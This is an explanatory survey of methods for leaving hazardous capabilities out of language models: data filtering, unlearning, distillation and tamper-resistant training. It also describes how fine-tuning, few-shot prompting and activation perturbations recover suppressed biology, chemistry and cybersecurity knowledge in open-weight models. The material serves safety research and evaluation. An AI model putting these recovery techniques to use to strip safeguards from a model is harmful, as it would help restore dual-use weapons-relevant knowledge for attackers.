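# Never-learned and suppressed capabilities in AI models: data filtering, distillation and resistance to retraining

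## Missing capabilities and hidden capabilities

Developers of general-purpose language models sometimes want a model that is competent in almost everything but weak in one subject. The subject is usually dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves good and harmful ends. For instance, the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. Narrowing a model means removing its ability in the chosen subject, the forget domain, while keeping its ability in everything else, the retain domain. The closest retain domain, such as biology when the forget domain is medicine, is the most easily damaged.

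Two models can fail the same question about rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence for different reasons. The developer of a filtered model deleted texts on hazardous virology before training began, so the model was never trained on them. A suppressed model learned virology along with everything else, and its developer then trained it further until it stopped giving useful answers. A user who can only type questions may be unable to tell the two models apart. Someone who has copies of both and can continue training them may be able to restore the suppressed model's ability with a short bout of training, but would have to teach the filtered model virology, which requires suitable texts and enough computing power.

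### Weights, training and release

A language model is a program together with a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how probable the program rates each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and runs through an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The quantity that this process lowers is cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

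L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that did occur. A token rated at one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token rated at one in a hundred adds 4.6. Low loss on medical articles outside the training data is therefore a sign that the model has absorbed some medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, rely on this measure for their smaller models, which do too badly on exam questions for an exam to reveal anything.

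Fine-tuning continues training after pretraining, in the same general way but on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 550 billion tokens and then tried to restore knowledge of the forget domain with 305 million, or about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface, where they can monitor traffic, block requests and withdraw a model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and fine-tune them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Refusal training and input filters suit the monitored interface but do little once the weights are public. EleutherAI, the research group that led the filtering study, argues in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post for limiting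 what a model knows, because a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses.

### Routes to a narrower model

Unlearning, the approach that takes the least compute, trains a finished model to remove a capability or a body of knowledge. Two methods, both of which produce a suppressed model, are gradient ascent and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Gradient ascent is a simple method that reverses ordinary training on text from the domain to be forgotten, which raises the model's loss on that text. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on other text to limit the damage. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations whenever it processes hazardous text, rather than targeting its outputs.

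Researchers disagree about what counts as "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word should apply only when a method, given a precisely specified set of training documents, produces a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without them. By that standard, gradient ascent is output suppression and RMU is obfuscation. Researchers who study hazardous capabilities mostly use the word more loosely, to describe what the training aims to do, whether or not it succeeds.

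Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to keep a model from learning a capability. The developer removes text that belongs to the forget domain and trains a model from scratch on the rest. This requires a full pretraining run and a judgement about every document, and the filter can miss text that belongs to the domain or remove text that doesn't.

A third route is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first apply unlearning to the teacher, then train a student with random starting weights to imitate it. Because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights without affecting those outputs has no obvious way to reach the student. The developer must train a new model but doesn't have to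 label the whole corpus, since the unlearning step in these experiments needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

Two further methods use the hazardous text during pretraining and still aim to leave the capability out of the final model:

- Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to the network, one for each dual-use subject, and steer what the model learns from that subject's text largely into its module. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of the capability.
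- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the corpus and then put part of the discarded text to use as a negative example. In their main experiments, every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining come with one step of gradient ascent on the documents that their classifier rates most medical.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. For a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, meaning that the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from random variation, if the true answer had been the other one. Because the definition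 concerns the weights, a wrong answer from the model is not enough to show removal. The fact may still be in the weights but no longer reach the output.

Looking inside a model does not always show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on a model after unlearning. The probes picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that their method had done more than mask the knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that a probe can miss information stored in the weights, and that such probes find little in models treated with RMU even though jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a safeguard, still extract hazardous information from them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch,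 in which unlearned models pass the standard checks on their outputs while much of the supposedly forgotten information remains recoverable from their internal representations.

Whether a capability counts as hidden or missing also depends on what an attacker can do. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger brings it out, and as erased if none does. It classes RMU as erasure, although the paper notes that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. This definition is sensible for a model that attackers can reach only through an interface, but it is too lenient for an open-weight model because attackers can change the weights.

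Researchers therefore use relearning tests, in which they fine-tune the narrowed model on forget-domain data and measure how fast the capability returns. The recovery cost is the tokens, computing power or money needed to reach a stated level of performance, and tamper resistance is the amount of such training that a model withstands. Some experiments measure the recovery cost for a fixed level of performance. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, count the tokens of PubMed medical articles that a narrowed model needs to match the medical loss of an unfiltered one, assuming the attacker uses the learning rate that gets there soonest. Other experiments fix the amount of training and measure the resulting performance. Roland and colleagues train every model on the same 512 forget-domain sequences, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, and record the lowest loss it reaches.

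The amount of fine-tuning a model needs to recover a capability is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that regains virology after a thousand steps may have retained the knowledge, or it may simply learn quickly. A natural baseline is an oracle model, trained on the same data with everything directly related to the forget domain perfectly filtered out. If a narrowed model relearns at the same pace as the oracle, it shows no sign of a head start. Much faster relearning means the model must have kept something, even if its behaviour gives no hint of it. Lee and colleagues trained a model to copy an oracle's outputs almost exactly, and it still relearned much faster than the oracle did.

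Deeb and Roger use a test that does not need the missing baseline. They collect nearly unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Learning the date of one event does not help with the date of another, so if accuracy on the held-out facts rises well above chance, the information must still have been in the weights. The test suits isolated facts better than connected skills, where practice on one part also teaches another.

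Both designs are limited because they measure only what the tested attacks achieved. A better attack may do more, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. The effort needed to recover a capability in a test is therefore an upper bound on what a determined attacker would need, and does not guarantee a minimum.

It may be possible to predict how much forgotten knowledge a model would recover without running a relearning attack. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that an internal measure of how accessible the knowledge remains, taken before any relearning, correlates with how much comes back afterwards. The measure ranks whole models by their vulnerability but does not predict which facts will return. It is useful as a warning, but its validity still depends on the relearning experiments used to check it.

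### "Never learned" as a matter of degree

Even an oracle model has some capability in its forget domain. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English documents that contained occasional snippets of French. Researchers found that it could produce basic French. A filter that works on whole documents would have either left those snippets in or removed a good deal of English along with them.

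Stray passages are only part of the reason. A model also learns some of the forget domain from neighbouring subjects, which share its vocabulary, facts and ways of reasoning. Roland and colleagues illustrate this with two million synthetic children's stories, sorted by topic. A filtered model with no training on stories about deadlines and time limits predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model did 65 per cent of the way through its training. A model needs mostly the same abilities to predict a story about a deadline as to predict any other children's story. Virology overlaps with general biology in a similar way, but has far more specialised content that general biology doesn't cover, and the amount of that content determines how much a filter can achieve.

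Yoon and colleagues point out that unlearning need not remove an ability that a model retrained without the disputed data (the oracle) would still have, since those data were not needed to produce it. An unlearned model that scores below the oracle in the forget domain has lost too much, probably including some legitimate ability. A filtered model can still learn a missing capability from new text, as any other model can, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery from filtered models too, given enough data or computing power.

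### Proxies for hazardous knowledge

Almost none of these experiments use truly dangerous material, because researchers would have to collect and handle it, and attackers could learn from a public test made from it. The most common substitute is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to write. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green is general science that every model should keep. Red is material such as instructions for producing smallpox. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and reverse genetics, the techniques for reconstructing viruses. The questions come from the yellow level and cover precursors, neighbours and components of the red material, on the theory that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack most of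 the red.

Li and colleagues could partly test this theory because their experts had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that the benchmark tracks knowledge of more dangerous facts, but it doesn't show whether relearning would restore both kinds of knowledge equally easily. A model that does badly on the benchmark probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model that does well may still be unable to put its facts together into a working plan.

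Models can also get some multiple-choice questions right without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and built another version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. A drop in the ordinary WMDP score can reflect lost knowledge or lost skill at guessing, so work that reports only that score is harder to interpret.

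Testing on WMDP also requires a model large enough to know the answers. Rathi and Radford had the resources to train models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (individual weights), which are too small to show much hazardous capability, so they used medicine as the forget domain. Small models learn some medicine, and biology is the obvious closest retain domain, which makes collateral damage visible. Glarou and Jaggi adopted the same pair. Lee and colleagues chose domains that overlap less with what the model should keep. They used Korean text for a model that should know only English, and multiplication and division for a model that should only add and subtract. With separate Korean and English collections, they could build something very close to a true oracle, which nobody can do for virology on the open web. The smaller overlap also makes the task easier than the real one, since hardly any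 ordinary English text teaches Korean.

Results from proxies are most trustworthy as comparisons between methods. If one method withstands ten times as much retraining as another on medicine, Korean and WMDP alike, the ranking has a good chance of holding for dangerous virology. The absolute figures do not carry over as well. Medical articles are free and plentiful, so the number of PubMed tokens needed to recover a capability measures how fast a model learns, but not how hard it is to find the texts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that finding the texts may be the larger obstacle for real hazards, but they add that nobody has worked out how the effort of assembling such a dataset relates to its effect. Model size is another limitation, since Glarou and Jaggi stop at about one billion parameters and do not claim that their trends extend to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

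### Narrowed models as bounded services

A provider could offer a narrowed general model as a specialised service, such as a programming assistant with no knowledge of virology. Roland and colleagues describe what each deployment can do as its capability profile, and connect this with the security principle of least privilege, under which users get only the permissions their task requires. Ideally, they would have a separately filtered model for each profile, but that means paying for a new pretraining run each time. Li and colleagues suggested a cheaper arrangement in which the public gets a model that has undergone unlearning, while approved users such as virologists and security professionals get the unrestricted original.

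Whether such a service is bounded depends on who can change the model's weights. If the provider keeps the weights and offers no fine-tuning, a suppressed model may be narrow enough in practice, but the boundary then depends as much on the provider's controls as on the model. If the weights are released or customers can fine-tune the model, the boundary depends entirely on how hard the suppressed capability is to recover. Evidence that a capability is missing has some value for closed models too. O'Brien and colleagues cite an argument from earlier work that resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model cannot do the harmful task, whereas a refusal is not.

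A filtered model is much less limited than the word "specialised" suggests. A model trained without virology data is still general in every other subject, and it can use virology that someone pastes into the prompt.

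## Why capabilities suppressed after training come back

Unlearning starts from weights that already encode the capability and changes them only as far as its training objective requires. The common objectives measure how the model predicts or processes hazardous text during unlearning, not how quickly the capability would return under further training. A method can therefore fully meet its objective and still leave most of the capability in the weights.

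### What the unlearning methods optimise

The main methods add together two terms, one computed on forget-domain text and one on retain-domain text. Gradient difference, the combined form of gradient ascent and ordinary training, minimises

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the weights and both terms are cross-entropy losses. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the forget term keeps pushing long after the model has become useless in the domain. When Lee and colleagues used Korean as the forget domain, a hundred steps of gradient difference raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to more than 30. A model that rated all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally probable would have a loss of about 12.5. The unlearned model was therefore confidently wrong about Korean, which is different from being ignorant of it.

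Maximum entropy training has a gentler target. It minimises

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ),

where L_uniform is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, between the model's predictions on forget text and a uniform distribution over all tokens. In the Korean experiment the loss settled at around 12, as the target implies, and the loss on English hardly moved.

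RMU works on the model's internal activations, with the objective

L(θ) = L_misdirect(θ) + L_preserve(θ).

The misdirection term is the squared distance between the model's activations on forget text, at chosen layers, and a random direction. The preservation term is the squared distance between the model's activations on retain text and the original model's activations on the same text.

Circuit breaking also works on activations. It trains low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the existing weights, at several layers. The training objective keeps the activations on retain text as they were and turns those on forget text until they are at right angles to the original ones, which is meant to erase any information they encode linearly. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking as their main post-training baseline because an earlier comparison had found it the most tamper-resistant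 method available. They also tested it together with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations to draw out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model not to show it.

These methods suppress capabilities effectively and with little compute, but relearning tests indicate that they don't remove them. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, ten steps of maximum entropy training cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 per cent to about 1 per cent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from about 88 to 80 per cent. The model had learned to multiply and divide over a thousand steps of pretraining, so it would be surprising if ten steps had erased those skills. When retrained, models treated with gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU all quickly regained their performance on the forget domain.

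### Imitating a model that never learned

Suppressed capabilities may come back because unlearning methods use crude training targets, such as uniform predictions or random activations. A model that has never seen Korean produces neither when it reads Korean text, so unlearning might work if it trained the model to behave like one that never learned the capability. Lee and colleagues tested this by using the outputs of such a model, called an oracle, as the ideal target.

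The language models had 100 million parameters. The reference model trained on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and the oracle trained on one billion tokens of English alone. The arithmetic models had 300 million parameters and used synthetic equations and word problems. The reference model trained on all four operations mixed with English text. The oracle trained on only addition and subtraction, with more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

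In each setting, the researchers then trained two students to imitate the oracle. One was the reference model, which already had the forbidden capability, and the other had the same architecture but random initial weights. Both minimised the KL divergence between the oracle's predictions and their own on text that included the forget domain, so they learned to reproduce the oracle's poor predictions about Korean as well as its good predictions about English. The divergence fell towards zero for both.

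Finally, the researchers fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forget domain for 500 steps, using about eight million tokens of Korean or two million tokens of arithmetic data. They repeated the runs at ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point in training, since an attacker could choose the rate. The student that had started as the reference model recovered the capability much faster than the other two. The student that had started from random weights relearned at nearly the same pace as the oracle. The gap appeared at every learning rate.

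The two students had the same teacher and training text, and they ended with almost the same outputs. They differed in their starting weights, so the faster recovery must come from something in the original weights that survived the imitation training. Many different weight settings can produce the same outputs. Gradient descent starting from a model fluent in Korean probably stops at a nearby setting that hides the fluency, because the objective doesn't reward going further.

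Training a model to imitate ignorance more realistically is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself. The models were small and the domains were unusually easy to separate, and Lee and colleagues say only that training on outputs is "likely insufficient" for robust unlearning. But they also gave unlearning two advantages that no developer would have in practice, a perfect oracle to copy and a full pass through the pretraining data in which to copy it. The randomly initialised student relearned slowly, which suggests that distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one could be a remedy.

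### The wrapper explanation

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a mechanism that could explain this result. In its account, fine-tuning usually leaves a capability in place and adds a small transformation on top, called a wrapper. If f is the computation the model learned in pretraining, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a minor adjustment that often sits in a few neurons in the later layers. Removing g restores the original output, f(x).

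Researchers tested this idea on tasks simple enough to trace inside the network. In one, a small model learned in pretraining to count how often the letter a occurs in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count the letter b. In the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could succeed by counting a and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model no longer counted a correctly. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability, and a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's activations. Retraining the model to count a took about 100 to 3,000 steps, depending on the set-up, while a comparison model that had learned only to count b in pretraining needed 4,500 steps.

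In an experiment closer to unlearning, Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After the most effective of the three fine-tuning procedures, 12 per cent of stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. They then trained all the models to write twists. After 30 steps, twists appeared in 44 to 56 per cent of stories from the models that had once had the ability and 31 per cent of those from the control. After 300 steps, the shares were 69 to 81 per cent and 44 per cent, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the samples were very small, so the consistent direction of the results is more informative than any single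 figure.

Gentle fine-tuning tends to produce wrappers, but not every change to a model is a wrapper. Jain and colleagues used learning rates ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining, as developers commonly do, and in some of their tests the higher of these rates did alter the underlying computation. Wrappers are most likely to form at low learning rates, which developers have good reason to choose if they want to keep the retain domain intact.

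### Recovering facts that the attacker never supplies

Experiments on small models trained on toy tasks don't show whether the same thing happens to real knowledge in a large model. In 2024, Deeb and Roger used their test on held-out facts to check this, mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to suppress three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining: the years of historical events, questions from MMLU (a broad exam-style benchmark) and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. From each set, they used 628 facts for the fine-tuning attack and held out 157.

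Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after this fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5 per cent. Stronger unlearning made little difference. When they increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on retained subjects had fallen to 25 per cent, fine-tuning still recovered the forgotten dates. Poor implementation is also an unlikely explanation, since an RMU model released by the method's inventors regained most of its lost accuracy.

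The one exception was an experiment in which Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. RMU again failed, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers the recovery rate stayed below 35 per cent. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so later training can easily overwrite them. They tried only one such dataset. Still, the result casts doubt on any evaluation that plants facts in a model and then shows that unlearning removes them, because hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, and the same methods did much worse on pretrained knowledge.

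### Harmless training is sometimes enough

An attacker may not need any data from the unlearned domain. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) examined RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, and found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the performance lost to unlearning. Even without training, rewording the questions or putting five worked examples in the prompt could raise accuracy on the unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

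O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in circuit breaking. They fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the settings they had used for attacks on hazardous biology. Circuit breaking's protection faded rapidly, with or without latent adversarial training. The same fine-tuning did not raise their filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, so the articles were not teaching the subject, and the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must already have been in their weights.

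The wrapper explanation would predict this. Training on ordinary text does nothing to preserve a transformation that matters only for hazardous biology, so any general change to the weights may disrupt it. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents and could remove the safeguard by accident. Deliberate attackers need very little effort, since they don't have to find hazardous texts. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the suppression methods available in 2025 and concluded that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer.

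### Training against the attacker

Designers of tamper-resistant methods accept that ordinary unlearning is fragile but regard this as a fault in the objective, which they can change. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) put the attack inside the training process. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first applies an ordinary safeguard and then minimises

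λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, E is the average over a set of such attackers, and the two λ values set the balance between resistance and general ability. In each round the method runs short fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, measures how well the attacked model handles hazardous text, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. Computing the exact effect of this adjustment through all 64 steps would be very expensive, so the method treats the attack's change to the weights as a fixed offset. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

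The result depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. When the researchers trained the model to maximise the attacker's cross-entropy loss, it learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. When they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the attack.

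They then tested TAR on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most were 500 steps long, and many were unlike the attacks used in training. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, averaged over the attacks, and the effect on general knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Forget domain | No safeguard | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no safeguard | General knowledge with TAR |
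|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

This is a large improvement over RMU, but it came with a large drop in general knowledge, of 7.5 to 12.6 percentage points. The averages make TAR look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. In biology, an average of 35.2 per cent could arise if about six of the 26 attacks restored the capability completely and the rest had no effect. Tamirisa and colleagues report that most attacks left accuracy near chance, but that resistance varied for some learning rates and forms of fine-tuning outside the range used in training. They expect developers can patch such gaps one at a time, and they demonstrate one patch. But developers must know of an attack to train against it, and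 attackers can look for new ones after the weights are public.

Other methods make fine-tuning harder without simulating an attacker. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains the model until its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that can change slightly while hardly altering the outputs, so that a short bout of fine-tuning has less effect. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on Korean and arithmetic with relearning attacks of 40 and 500 steps, and both became significantly less effective as the attacks grew stronger. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model supplied by the method's designers, trying a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than usual. They recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original, unprotected model.

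### How strong the tests are

The RepNoise result shows that a durability claim depends on how thoroughly testers search for a working attack. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) present case studies of several recent defences that were claimed to withstand changes to the weights. They show that these defences are very hard to evaluate and that an evaluation can easily make them look more durable than they are. They recommend limiting each claim to a narrow, well-defined set of attacker capabilities.

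O'Brien and colleagues cite this work and one other evaluation as finding that TAR struggled against fine-tuning attacks and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own comparison for this reason, and because it is expensive and delicate to train. The original TAR results can still be correct for the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues ran. Those results support the claim that TAR resists most fine-tuning attacks that last a few hundred steps and resemble those in its training, but not the much broader claim that an open-weight model is safe to release.

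The same caution applies to newer methods. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to suppress hazardous skills without harming related legitimate science. The method records the model's activations on harmless questions from the same field, finds the main directions in which those activations vary, and allows only weight changes that have no effect along these directions. In tests on models of three to four billion parameters, ordinary unlearning with low-rank adapters lost half its effect within 30 steps of relearning, while the new method held for all 100 steps of the test. But O'Brien and colleagues tested for 10,000 steps. In some cases the new method had also suppressed little to begin with. One version lowered a model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent.

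Ronchetti's prompting results also suggest that some of the capability remains. The unlearning cut the share of harmful requests that one model fulfilled from 17.9 to 1.5 per cent. When a single legitimate scientific example preceded the request, the share was 15.8 per cent, about ten times as high, though still well below the original model's 37.4 per cent under the same conditions. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations at much lower cost than retraining it.

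## Removing hazardous documents before pretraining

Unlearning has to remove what a model has already learned in pretraining. Deleting the relevant documents before pretraining avoids that problem, but developers first have to find them among hundreds of millions of others. Experts can't read that many, and using a large language model to read them would be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter for biological hazards that is cheap to run, then trained models from scratch with and without it. The models differ only in their data, so any gap between them in knowledge of hazardous biology is an effect of the filter.

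### A word list and a classifier

The first stage of the filter is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. The researchers built it from WMDP's forget set, a collection of 24,453 biology papers that includes those used to create the benchmark's questions. They gave 15,231 of the papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and asked it to extract scientific terms that would rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also compared the forget set with general biology papers, and kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in the forget set. The final list includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

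A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This simple text search clears more than 90 per cent of the corpus. The remaining documents go to ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that the researchers fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a document contains hazardous knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' illustration, a sentence about Albert Camus skips the classifier. Advice to cover your cough so as not to spread pathogens goes to the classifier and passes. The classifier rejects a text that begins to list the steps needed to create a pathogen.

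Scientific papers alone would not have trained the classifier well, because the same knowledge can appear on the web in a news article or a set of exam questions. The researchers therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams. They also had the larger model label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. The classifier reads a long document in chunks, and the filter rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, an estimated risk of just over one per cent. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. The whole procedure added less than one per cent to the computation used for training.

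Training had two phases. The models first read 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase, in which developers restart the learning rate and use a richer mix of material. Half of the annealing mix was more web text, and most of the rest was academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of instructions with answers. The two main filtered models differ only in this second phase:

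| Model | Filter in pretraining | Documents removed | Filter in annealing | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Blocklist only | 8.42% | Blocklist only | 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Blocklist only | 8.42% | Blocklist, then classifier | 4.96% |

The blocklist alone removes every document containing two listed terms. Adding the classifier makes the filter more lenient, because the classifier can clear documents that the blocklist flagged. The "weak" model differs less from the strictly filtered one than its name suggests, since it had the same strict filter for ten elevenths of its training. The researchers replaced the deleted text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. For the weak version, the replacements included documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific writing roughly the same.

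### Measuring what the filter removed

The models all have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, and used the rest of their budget to train additional filtered versions. The table gives accuracy before any relearning. Random guessing would score 25 per cent in every column.

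| Model | All questions | Questions guessable from the options | Remaining questions | Cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The first column is hard to interpret because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, which is higher than either filtered model. To find guessable questions, the researchers gave three language models only the answer options, and the models chose correctly 50 to 55 per cent of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, which make up the second column. The third column covers the remaining 868.

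The cloze version hides the options instead. For each possible answer a, made up of n tokens, the test computes the average log-probability that the model gives to those tokens after the question q,

s(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(a_i | q, a_1, …, a_{i−1}),

and counts the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops short answers from winning merely because they are short. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "both A and D" among the answers.

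The filtered models score nine or ten points above chance on the repaired multiple-choice test, but at or near chance on the repaired cloze test. The most likely reason is that some multiple-choice questions can still be guessed from their answer options, because the repair removed a question only if all three models guessed it. The published figures imply that those three models would still get about 27 to 34 per cent of the remaining 868 questions right without reading them, so a filtered model that scores 34 or 35 per cent may have learned very little virology. Visible options also allow a model with general biology knowledge to rule out implausible answers.

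One of the attacks supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 sample questions to compute a disturbance to the model's internal activations that was meant to produce correct answers on any question. It was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but failed on the cloze questions. Thirty-two questions are too few to teach a model much virology, and the researchers suspect that the disturbance instead brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

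The cloze test, by contrast, can miss partial knowledge. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, scores 52.4 per cent on the remaining multiple-choice questions, nine points above the unfiltered model, but the two are level on the cloze questions. A filtered model that scores at chance on the cloze test therefore lacks most of the unfiltered model's knowledge, but may still have some.

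The filtered models might also have scored badly because they lacked exam practice, if the filter had removed many documents that look like exams. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents that they had first screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so a lack of practice can't explain the gap.

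As long as nobody alters a model's weights, filtering has no clear advantage over suppression. Circuit breaking the unfiltered model lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but filtering lowered scores on cloze questions slightly more. Prompt attacks also gave mixed results. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt recovered more knowledge from the filtered models than from the circuit-broken ones, but a computer-optimised string of characters placed before the question recovered more from the circuit-broken models on average.

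### Relearning the missing biology

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology. They made two passes through the WMDP forget set, the same papers they had used to build the blocklist, for a total of 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps of 16 sequences each. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only low-rank adapters, and averaged the results.

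The circuit-broken model returned to the level of the unfiltered baseline after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved, but O'Brien and colleagues describe them as "still noticeably worse" than the baseline at the end. This was true for both question formats and both filters. The paper gives the scores after relearning only in a plot, which shows the order of the models but not the exact size of the remaining gap. From these results, the researchers estimate that filtered models withstand more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best post-training methods.

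The attack was unusually favourable to the attacker in one respect, because experts had selected the training papers and the exam questions came from the same literature. A real attacker would have to assemble such a collection. The filtered models still stayed behind the baseline, which is strong evidence that the filter had removed something they could not quickly recover.

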